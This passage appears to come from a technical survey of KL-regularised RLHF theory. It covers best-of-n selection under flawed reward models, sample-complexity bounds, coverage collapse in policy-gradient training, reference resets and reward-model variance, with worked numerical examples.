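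Converting scores to ranks makes a large difference in the opening example. The table shows the true reward each method reaches at its best setting. Every method except best-of-n has unlimited samples, and ties in rank are broken at random.

| Method | Overrated group scored 2 | Overrated group scored 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| Chi-squared optimum | 0.980 | 0.833 |
| Random draw from the top fraction | 0.990 | 0.990 |
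| Soft best-of-n on raw scores | 0.334 | 0.013 |
| Soft best-of-n on ranks | 0.945 | 0.945 |

With raw scores, any $\beta$ that favours the good responses over the worthless ones favours the overrated ones even more. Fewer samples would help, since soft best-of-n can always match best-of-n with a small $\beta$. The example suits rank-based methods because its only large score is a mistake.

### Choosing n from data

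A developer who can measure the true reward on some responses can look for the peak directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a method called HedgeTune for this. It takes a set of responses with both proxy and true rewards and converts the proxy rewards to ranks $u$. It then finds the $n$ at which the expected true reward of best-of-$n$ stops changing:

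$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0,$$

where $r^*(u)$ is the true reward at rank $u$. The left-hand side is the derivative of the expected true reward with respect to $n$. For the tilted distribution that soft best-of-n approximates, the corresponding condition is that the covariance between rank and true reward is zero. In other words, $\beta$ should fall until, among the responses the policy now gives, a higher proxy reward no longer predicts a higher true reward.

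To justify searching for a single peak, Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once. The theorem does not hold this generally. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses that the reward model ranks between 90% and 99% or in the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward of best-of-$n$ is then 0.09 at $n = 1$, 0.71 at $n = 25$, 0.055 near $n = 460$ and almost 1 at $n = 100{,}000$, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold for best-of-$n$ if the true reward rises with rank up to some point and falls after it. Otherwise, a search that stops at the first turning point it finds may miss a better $n$.

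Best-of-Poisson samples $n + 1$ responses, where $n$ is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. When the rewards are ranks, its KL divergence from the reference model is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same expected proxy reward. It therefore closely approximates the KL-penalised optimum with only $\mu$ to tune, but, like that optimum, it is vulnerable to errors in the reward.

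In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues sampled 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and made the true reward fall as the proxy reward rose among the top-scoring responses. When this reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\beta$ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around $n = 50$. A more realistic test used AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the true reward. The proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning found the peak in true reward for all three methods when overoptimisation appeared. If the true reward fell throughout as the proxy reward rose, it was best not to select among the samples.

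Tuning can only correct for errors that appear in the calibration data. In the opening example, a calibration set of 1,000 responses would include none from the overrated group 90% of the time, and the true reward would then seem to increase indefinitely with $n$. A developer would need about 30,000 responses with true rewards to have a 95% chance of including at least one overrated response. HedgeTune also averages over prompts, so the $n$ it chooses may be too large for prompts on which the reward model is unusually poor.

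## How much data the guarantees need

The regret bounds for imperfect rewards take the reward model's error as given, but in practice that error depends on how many labels the developer collects. The sample complexity is the number of labels that suffices for a given accuracy. Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for that accuracy, measured as the largest acceptable shortfall from the optimum. Suppose first that labelers give each response a noisy numerical rating, that rewards lie between 0 and $B$, and that the true reward is one of $N$ candidates. The candidate that best fits $n$ ratings then has a mean squared error of about $B^2\log N/n$ on responses like the rated ones.

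The typical error then shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ ratings, which suggests that reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ ratings. When the shortfall includes the KL penalty as well as the reward, about $1/\varepsilon$ ratings can be enough.

### Why the reward error enters squared

Let $\delta = \hat r - r^*$ be the error of the learned reward, $\pi^*$ the penalised optimum for the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the one for the learned reward. By the shortfall identity, $\hat\pi$ falls short by $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Since $\hat\pi$ is $\pi^*$ reweighted by $e^{\delta/\beta}$,

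$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\delta] - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(\delta)}{2\beta}.$$

The approximation is a Taylor expansion for errors that are small relative to $\beta$. The terms linear in $\delta$ cancel because the objective is flat at its maximum. The formula becomes exact if the variance is taken under the optimal policy for the reward $r^* + t\delta$, for some $t$ between 0 and 1. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar bound with the mean square of $\delta$ in place of half its variance.

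In the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 3 and $\beta = 1$, overrating the excellent response by 1 lowers the penalised objective by 0.120. Overrating it by 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.0012, a hundred times less. A mean squared error proportional to $1/n$ therefore gives a shortfall proportional to $1/(\beta n)$, and reducing the shortfall to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ ratings.

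Older proofs reached $1/\varepsilon^2$ because they started from $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\delta] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\delta]$ and then bounded the two averages separately. The first step loosens the bound only slightly. For the error of 0.1, the difference between the averages is 0.0024, about twice the true shortfall, whereas the sum of their absolute values is 0.087.

### Two rounds of ratings

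The variance in this argument is an average over policies near the optimum, whereas the first ratings cover the reference model's responses. Zhao and colleagues deal with this by collecting ratings twice. The developer rates $m$ responses from the reference model, fits a reward by least squares and computes the penalised optimum for it. This intermediate policy then produces $n$ new responses for rating, and the developer fits the final reward to both sets. Up to constant factors, the output is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, except with probability $p$, if

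$$m = \frac{D^2B^2\log(N/p)}{\beta^2}, \qquad n = \frac{B^2\log(N/p)}{\beta\,\varepsilon}.$$

For an infinite class of rewards, $N$ is the number of functions needed to approximate every member closely. $D^2$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the squared difference between two candidate rewards on a single response can exceed their mean squared difference on the reference model's responses.

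The first round makes the mean squared error about $\beta^2/D^2$, so the error on any one response is at most about $\beta$. This error changes the optimum's probability ratios by at most a constant factor, $e^4$ in the proof. The intermediate policy therefore covers the true optimum well, and sampling from it reveals the errors that affect the shortfall.

Coverage appears only in $m$, which does not grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With $B = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$, $D^2 = 100$ and $\log(N/p) = 10$, and ignoring constants, the first round takes 100,000 ratings. The second round takes 10,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a million for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. But $D^2$ is at least a million if two candidate rewards differ only on a response that the reference model gives once in a million samples.

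Under the local coverage condition from the earlier section, the same paper's guarantee requires a number of ratings proportional to $C_\kappa/(\beta\varepsilon)$, so coverage multiplies the entire requirement. No method can improve much on the dependence on $\varepsilon$, because for $\beta$ below ¼ and small $\varepsilon$, every algorithm needs at least a constant times $\min\{1/(\beta\varepsilon),\, 1/\varepsilon^2\}\log N$ ratings on some problem.

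A developer with a fixed dataset cannot collect the second round of data. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that the lower bound is then multiplied by a factor $C^*$, which measures how well the data cover the policy that maximises the penalised reward. A pessimistic algorithm achieves the $1/\varepsilon$ rate if the data cover that one policy.

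### Exploring instead of assuming coverage

If labeling continues throughout training, training can steer the policy toward responses whose rewards are uncertain. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an algorithm, KL-UCB, that does this. In each round it fits a reward to all the ratings so far and adds a bonus to each response's fitted reward, with larger bonuses where the data leave the reward more uncertain. It then samples from the penalised optimum for the sum. The bonuses are chosen so that, with high probability, the sum is at least the true reward for every response, an approach known as optimism.

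Optimistic reward estimates remove the need for a coverage assumption. When the estimate's errors are all positive, tilting a policy further towards overrated responses cannot lower the estimate's mean squared error under that policy. The shortfall is therefore at most $1/\beta$ times the mean squared error under the current policy, whose responses are the next to be rated. Whenever the policy gives a response whose reward is uncertain, the new rating reduces that uncertainty.

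Over $T$ rounds, the shortfalls add up to at most a constant times

$$\frac{d\,\log(NT/p)}{\beta}.$$

Here $d$ is the eluder dimension, which limits how often new responses can surprise someone who has seen the earlier ones. The logarithm comes from summing the squares of the uncertainties. The uncertainty about a single response is about $1/\sqrt k$ after $k$ ratings, so its square is about $1/k$, and over a million ratings these squares add up to about 14. Earlier proofs summed the uncertainties themselves, which add up to about 2,000 over the same ratings, and got a total that grows as $\sqrt T$.

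*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter result for $K$ unrelated responses to one prompt. Total regret can be kept to at most about $K(\log T)^2/\beta$, and on some problems every algorithm incurs at least a constant times $K\log T/\beta$.

The bonus takes a lot of computation for a large model. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* omits it and samples from the optimum for the fitted reward. This works because the KL penalty already forces some exploration. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probabilities that two penalised optima give to the same response differ by a factor of at most $e^{2/\beta}$. However, Ji and colleagues note that the same factor appears in the greedy bound. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 485 million.

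### The slower rate returns for reward alone

Suppose a prompt has two responses that the reference model gives equally often, with average ratings of 0.51 and 0.49. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model already scores within 0.0005 of the optimum on the penalised objective, so reaching accuracy 0.001 on that objective requires no data. Its average reward is still 0.01 below that of the better response. If every rating is 0 or 1, identifying the better response with 95% confidence takes about 3,400 ratings of each. Halving the gap between the average ratings would quadruple that number. The fast rate is possible partly because such small differences have little effect on the penalised objective.

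A lower penalty can also offset much of a loss in reward. If the reward model underrates the excellent response in the three-response example by 0.1, the expected reward falls by 0.061, but the penalty falls by 0.059, so the shortfall is only 0.0012. The loss of reward is linear in the error, so keeping that loss below $\varepsilon$ can require about $1/\varepsilon^2$ ratings even at a fixed $\beta$.

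To approach the best unpenalised reward, the developer must also weaken the penalty. Let $\pi'$ be a comparison policy $\kappa$ nats from the reference model. A policy $\pi$ whose penalised shortfall is at most $\varepsilon/2$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*] \ge J(\pi) \ge J(\pi') - \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r^*] - \beta\kappa - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/(2\kappa)$ makes the total loss at most $\varepsilon$. With this $\beta$, the two-round formulas give $4\kappa^2D^2/\varepsilon^2$ for the first round and $4\kappa/\varepsilon^2$ for the second, each multiplied by $B^2\log(N/p)$. The table uses $\kappa = 5$ and omits this common factor.

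| $\varepsilon$ | First round, $\beta = 0.1$ | Second round, $\beta = 0.1$ | First round, $\beta = \varepsilon/10$ | Second round, $\beta = \varepsilon/10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $100\,D^2$ | 100 | $10^4D^2$ | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | $100\,D^2$ | 1,000 | $10^6D^2$ | 200,000 |
| 0.001 | $100\,D^2$ | 10,000 | $10^8D^2$ | 20 million |

The first two columns of counts are for a shortfall on the penalised objective, and the last two are for a shortfall in reward. For reward, the counts in both rounds grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the larger count is multiplied by coverage.

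Ji and colleagues find the same change in online learning with $K$ responses and $T$ rounds. Once $\beta$ falls below $\sqrt{K/T}$, the total shortfall, or regret, grows as $\sqrt{KT}$, just as it does without a penalty. With 100 responses and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is $\beta = 0.1$. They also warn that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret may do poorly on ordinary regret.

### Comparisons and the range of rewards

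Most preference data consist of comparisons, which contain little information about the size of the reward gap when one response is much better than the other. Under Bradley-Terry, the win rate at a reward gap $g$ is $\sigma(g)$. Its slope, $\sigma(g)(1-\sigma(g))$, is close to $e^{-g}$ for large gaps, so a large change in the gap barely changes the win rate. The table gives the approximate number of comparisons needed to estimate a gap with a standard error of 0.5.

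| Reward gap | Win rate of the better response | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 88,000 |

In the two-round theorem of 2024, the factor $B^2$ becomes $e^B$ when comparisons replace ratings. At $B = 10$, the factor is about 22,000 instead of 100. Zhao and colleagues attribute the exponential factor to the shape of the preference function and note that it is common in the literature. It matters for questions with one correct answer because their reward gaps are large.

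*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exponential data requirement comes from the choice of which responses are compared. Many online methods compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. As the policy improves, its responses win almost every time, even when they are far from the best, so the comparisons give little information about which of them are better. For example, responses with rewards of 10 and 11 both beat a response with reward 0 more than 99.99% of the time, but the better one wins 73% of the time when the two are compared directly.

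The SE-POPO algorithm works in intervals, keeping one opponent policy fixed during each interval and then replacing it with the policy that the interval produced. To encourage exploration, it adds a term to the DPO loss that favours policies with a high predicted win rate against the current opponent. A lemma shows that if a response's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, its reward shortfall from the best response is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of rewards. The resulting sample complexity is polynomial in $R_{\max}$, which answers an open question from earlier work that had conjectured that exponential dependence might be unavoidable.

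Gradual improvement reduces the number of comparisons needed. Estimating a reward gap of 10 directly takes 88,000 comparisons. If there are nine intermediate responses spaced 1 apart, comparing neighbours and adding up the ten estimated gaps gives the same standard error with about 2,000 comparisons in total. The saving depends on finding responses of intermediate quality. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later methods that also optimise win rate to avoid the exponential factor.

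### Many steps with random outcomes

In text generation, the next state is simply the text so far plus the chosen token. If a task includes users' replies or the output of external tools, chance also affects what happens next. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, studies learning from a fixed dataset in this setting. A problem has $K$ combinations of state and action, rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and an effective horizon of $H$ steps. The data cover the penalised optimum with coefficient $C$, the largest ratio between how often the optimum and the data visit a combination. For $C \ge 4$ and small $\varepsilon$, every method needs at least a constant times

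$$\frac{K\,C\,H^3}{\varepsilon\,\max\{\varepsilon, \beta\}}$$

samples on some problem. The denominator contains both rates, $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ when $\varepsilon$ is below $\beta$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$ otherwise. By Liu's account, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) settles the one-step case with the same formula at $H = 1$. Liu's pessimistic algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithms when $\beta \ge 1.4H$. The penalty is then so strong that the optimum at most roughly doubles the probability of any action.

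Coverage itself can fail over many steps. When outcomes are fixed, the earlier limit on probability ratios becomes $e^{H/\beta}$ for a complete sequence of $H$ steps, but no such limit holds when outcomes are random. For example, in a chain of states, the action "go" might lead half the time to a large payoff and half the time to the next state. The optimal policy chooses "go" more often than the reference policy does because of the possible payoff. A run that reaches the end of the chain has missed the payoff at every state, but each choice of "go" was more likely under the optimal policy. The ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give this run therefore grows with the length of the chain.

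Liu proves that the reference policy still covers the optimum up to a power law. If an event has probability $q$ under the optimum, its probability under the reference policy is at least

$$e^{-2.75H/\beta}\,q^{\,1+6H/\beta}.$$

For $q = 0.1$ and $\beta = H$, this guarantees only $6 \times 10^{-9}$, while the bound for fixed outcomes gives 0.037. The power law still gives a sample size polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ without any coverage assumption, again for $\beta \ge 1.4H$. Some loss is unavoidable, but the extra factor in Liu's lower bound becomes large only when $H/\varepsilon$ exceeds about ten million.

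Liu also shows how a method without pessimism can fail. One common action succeeds three-quarters of the time, while each of many rare actions succeeds half the time and appears about once in the data. The rare actions that happened to succeed look perfect, so at small $\beta$ the optimum for the estimated model favours them and loses a constant fraction of the achievable reward. The pessimistic algorithm avoids this. But in Liu's simulation of a different problem with a strong penalty, the method without pessimism did better than the pessimistic ones.

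### Testing a trained policy

A developer can also ask how well a finite test measures a policy's true objective. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, consider a test with $n$ new prompts and $k$ responses to each. The test uses a learned reward, and it clips each log ratio $\ell = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, as training software often does to limit noise. With rewards between 0 and 1, the measured value differs from the true one by at most

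$$(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/p)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/p)}{2nk}}\right) + \sqrt{C}\,s + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max\{0, |\ell|-\tau\}\big],$$

except with probability $p$. The first term is sampling error. The second is the Cauchy-Schwarz bound from the section on coverage, where $s$ is the reward model's root mean squared error on its training distribution and $C$ now also reflects any change in the prompts. The third is the bias from clipping, which more test data cannot remove.

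For 10,000 prompts with one response each, $\beta = 0.1$, $\tau = 10$ and $p = 0.05$, the sampling error is at most 0.09. Choosing the best of 100 saved versions of the model on the same test raises this limit to 0.13. For a fixed amount of compute, the bound is smallest with one response per prompt if a response to a new prompt takes no more compute than another response to an old one. If reading a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, the bound is smallest with four responses per prompt. Minimising the first and third terms together gives a rule for setting $\tau$. In this example, the rule clips about the largest 6% of the log ratios. It is only a heuristic when the developer sets $\tau$ from the test data.

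### Numbers at language-model scale

The sampling term gives a usable number because it applies to a finished policy and does not depend on model size, but it covers only the error in measuring the proxy objective. The reward term has the same weakness as the earlier coverage bounds. With $s = 0.02$, it exceeds the reward range once the policy is 7.8 nats from the reference model. Tang and colleagues do not derive how many preference labels a developer needs.

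The sample-complexity bounds are far too large. A reward model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent up to $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ functions, so $\log N$ is about 11 billion. With $B = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second round alone requires about $10^{13}$ ratings, before any constants, whereas InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Much of the difference is probably because the bound counts every function the network could represent, without accounting for what it learned in pretraining. Bounds with a factor $K$ are even larger, because $K$ counts every possible response or every combination of text and next token. Liu's constants are so large that, even for the small simulated problems, the bounds exceed the loss from keeping the reference policy.

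Zhao and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that the fast rate matches practice, because developers have substantially improved models of 52 and 671 billion parameters with tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. But those models had already been extensively pretrained, and none of the examples includes a comparison of training with and without a KL penalty, so we can't tell from them how much of the efficiency comes from the penalty.

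## Whether training reaches the optimum

Most of the guarantees so far describe a policy that maximises its objective exactly. Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps and can slow down far from the maximum. Best-of-n achieved higher reward than PPO and GRPO at the same KL divergence, and slow optimisation is one possible reason. Reward minus the KL penalty is concave in the response probabilities, so any local maximum over them is also the global maximum, but it is not concave in the network's weights, so training can go through long stretches where the gradient almost vanishes.

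### The policy-gradient update

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, samples responses from the current policy and makes each one more likely in proportion to its reward. With the KL penalty, the average update direction is

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y)\right].$$

The log ratio also depends on the weights, but its gradient averages to zero. Subtracting the same number, called a baseline, from every response's reward makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

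Suppose, as in the DPO example, that each response has its own adjustable score. Write $Q(y)$ for the quantity in round brackets. The gradient for the score of $y$ is then

$$\pi(y)\,\big(Q(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[Q]\big),$$

so a response's score changes in proportion to its current probability. In the earlier example, the poor, fair and excellent responses have rewards 0, 1 and 3 and probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The first step changes their scores in the proportions −0.28, 0.15 and 0.13. The fair response gains more than the excellent one because it is five times as common.

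PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. It weights each response by $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, and clips this ratio to a limited range. A second network estimates the expected reward, which serves as the baseline. GRPO does not use this network. Instead, it samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Both algorithms still learn only from responses that the policy currently gives.

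### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that REINFORCE can push the probability of the best response almost to zero while the expected reward rises. Their example has one prompt, whose best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6 under the reference model. A good response has probability 1/3 and reward $1 - 3\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept. About $1/\varepsilon$ responses with reward 0 share the remaining probability of 1/2. The reference model covers the best response well, since 26 samples include it 99% of the time.

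Let $p$, $q$ and $b$ be the current probabilities of the best response, the good response and the worthless group. Suppose for now that there is no penalty, the steps are small and we can ignore $3\varepsilon$. The expected reward is then $1-b$. The rewards of the best and good responses both exceed it by $b$, so their scores rise at rates $pb$ and $qb$. Each worthless response is so rare that its score hardly moves. The ratios $b/p$ and $b/q$ therefore both fall at the rate $b^2$, and their difference stays at its initial value, $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$. Since $b/q$ is positive, $p$ is always less than two-thirds of $b$, so as training drives the probability of the worthless group towards zero, the probability of the best response also falls towards zero.

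| Worthless group | Good response | Best response | Expected reward (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| 0.200 | 0.688 | 0.112 | 0.80 |
| 0.030 | 0.950 | 0.020 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.0007 | 0.999 |

The $3\varepsilon$ advantage eventually reverses the trend, but only once the best response is about $1/(6\varepsilon)$ times as likely as the whole worthless group. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this ratio is 16, and training approaches it slowly because the best response's score grows at a rate proportional to its tiny probability.

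The problem is this severe only when there are many worthless responses. If there were only one, its score would fall quickly, and the best response's probability would drop only to order $\varepsilon$ before recovering. Language models have vast numbers of worthless responses, but the probabilities of these responses depend on the same parameters, so one update can make many of them less likely.

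A KL penalty takes effect too late to prevent the collapse. The penalised optimum is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward only if $\beta$ is at most $3\varepsilon/\log 4$, which is 0.022 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If the best response becomes a thousand times rarer, the penalty raises its $Q$ by only $0.022 \times \log 1{,}000 = 0.15$, and the update multiplies this by the response's probability, which is now small. The KL divergence doesn't reveal the problem either. A policy that always gives the good response is 1.10 nats from the reference model and only 0.024 below the maximum of the penalised objective, although the exact optimum gives the best response two-thirds of the time.

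The theorem covers every $\beta$, including zero, and every learning rate $\alpha$ up to 0.2, with exact gradients. If the policy eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, then at some earlier step the best response had a probability of at most $7e^{-1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$. The number of steps is at least

$$\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

This bound is almost vacuous at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it requires at least 680 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 57 billion at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. A policy stuck on the good response loses only $3\varepsilon$ in reward, so the theorem shows only that the last small amount of reward can be out of reach. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also simulate a version with a larger gap, in which the good response has reward 0.8 and the best one starts with probability 1/16. There the reward stalls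 for a long time, and training takes 7,364 steps to reach 0.99.

### Resetting the reference

Their remedy is to train in rounds. Each round makes the current policy $\pi_t$ the new reference and applies a strong penalty for leaving it:

$$\pi_{t+1} \approx \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

If every round reaches its exact optimum, each multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and normalises, so after $t$ rounds

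$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

This multiplication favours the best response however rare it is, whereas the effect of a single gradient step depends on that response's probability. In the collapse example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$, the odds of the best response against the good one grow by 3% per round. The best response gains probability in every round, and after 47 rounds the policy is within 0.01 of the best reward.

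A strong penalty also makes each round easier to solve. The round's optimum is close to the policy it starts from, so responses that matter do not become too rare to affect the gradient. But a round needs more than one gradient step for the penalty to have any effect. At the start of a round the policy equals the reference, so every log ratio is zero and the penalty contributes nothing to the gradient. Resetting the reference after every step is therefore the same as having no penalty. In the simulation, training reached a reward of 0.99 after 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps, and after 520 steps with a reset every 10.

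The guarantee allows for some error in each round. Let $C$ be the coverage coefficient of the policy that gives only the reference model's optimal responses. Suppose that each of $T$ rounds ends within $1/(64\,C\,T^2\log(eT))$ nats of its own optimum. Then the final reward is within

$$\frac{\beta\log(2C)}{T}$$

of the best possible. For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives optimal responses at least half as often as the reference model did. With $C = 100$, $\beta = 1$ and a target shortfall of 0.01, the theorem asks for 530 rounds, each accurate to about $8\times10^{-11}$ nats. Nobody could expect such accuracy from training a network, though resets may work with much less.

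### Which algorithms the guarantee covers

Huang, Jiang and colleagues count gradient steps for a softmax linear policy, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features and training changes only the weights. They also assume that the reward is bounded, correct and an exact weighted sum of the same features. The table gives the number of steps that suffices for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$, leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the features and reward weights.

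| Method, with resets | Gradient steps |
|---|---|
| PPO without clipping | $C/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Squared loss with the mean reward as baseline (Kimi) | $C^{5/4}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ |
| Squared loss on pairs of responses (Rebel) | $C/\varepsilon^3$ |

The squared-loss methods use the same identity as DPO, with $\pi_t$ as the reference, and use least squares to fit $\beta\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ to the reward minus a constant for each prompt. Moonshot AI used this approach to train Kimi K1.5 and K2. Replacing the unknown constant with the mean reward biases the result, and controlling this bias in the proof requires a stronger penalty and more rounds. Rebel fits the difference between two responses to the same prompt, which cancels the constant.

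The guarantee for PPO with clipping concerns only the number of samples needed and assumes that each round's optimisation problem can be solved. It does not require a linear policy. Clipping limits how much a few large ratios can distort an estimate from a finite batch, but the proof still relies on the KL penalty to keep each round's optimum nearby. The analysis clips ratios for whole responses to between 0.14 and 7.4 and uses raw rewards, so it covers only simplified forms of PPO and GRPO.

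A squared loss alone does not prevent the collapse. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) show in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* that when training samples fresh responses from the current policy at every step, the gradient of the squared loss with a fixed reference is proportional to the KL-penalised policy gradient. With exact gradients and a rescaled learning rate, training then follows the same path as REINFORCE.

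### What resets do to closeness

After $t$ rounds of exact optimisation, the policy is the tilted distribution with penalty strength $\beta/t$ against the original model. A single round with that weaker penalty has the same optimum. Resets therefore change how easily gradient training reaches a distant policy, but they do not keep the policy close to the original model.

In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the policy gives the excellent response 99.8% of the time after four rounds. The four policies are 0.68, 0.49, 0.08 and 0.01 nats from their immediate references, or 1.25 nats in total, but the last one is 2.98 nats from the original model. A developer who wants to keep the policy near the original model has to measure that distance separately and stop training before it grows too large.

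This matters when the reward is wrong. In the earlier example, the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by 20. At $\beta = 2$, the policy gives that response 2% of the time after the first round and 99.8% after the second. The guarantee for resets assumes a correct reward, so it does not cover this case.

### Accurate rewards and slow training

Training can also be slow because of the reward model. A policy-gradient update depends on how much each response's reward differs from the average, so it is small if all the likely responses have similar scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

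$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

Reducing the variance by a factor of a thousand makes this lower bound ten times larger. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, and to any network that produces tokens through a softmax. It assumes exact gradients and infinitesimal steps.

Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, measures how often the model ranks two responses correctly and ignores the gaps between their scores. A perfectly accurate model can give nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to produce, which makes training arbitrarily slow. A model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can still train the policy faster if it scores one good response much higher than the rest. The proof of this comparison uses a separate score for each response. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking.

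The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that singles out one good response can train a policy that already gives that response but fail to train one that almost never does.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B and treated the ArmoRM reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from other models, and built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their ranking. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they trained the policy for six epochs with RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE that uses the average reward of the other samples as its baseline.

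| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, only the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy, half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Proxy, only other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, even training on ArmoRM itself was slower than training on one of the proxies. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the compressed one strongly affects them.

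High variance helps only while the proxy still tracks the true reward reasonably well. With longer training on the proxies, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score for every policy, but its inaccuracy kept the true reward from rising as much. The best reward model depended on the policy.

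### Estimating the KL term

Training software cannot sum over all responses, so it estimates the KL divergence from samples. With $\rho = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the three common estimators are

$$k_1 = \log\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac1\rho - 1 + \log\rho.$$

$k_1$ and $k_3$ both average to the KL divergence over the policy's own samples. Developers like $k_3$ because it is never negative and is usually less noisy than $k_1$. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, incorrectly prints $k_3$ with $\rho$ and $1/\rho$ exchanged, which would average to the chi-squared divergence minus the KL divergence.

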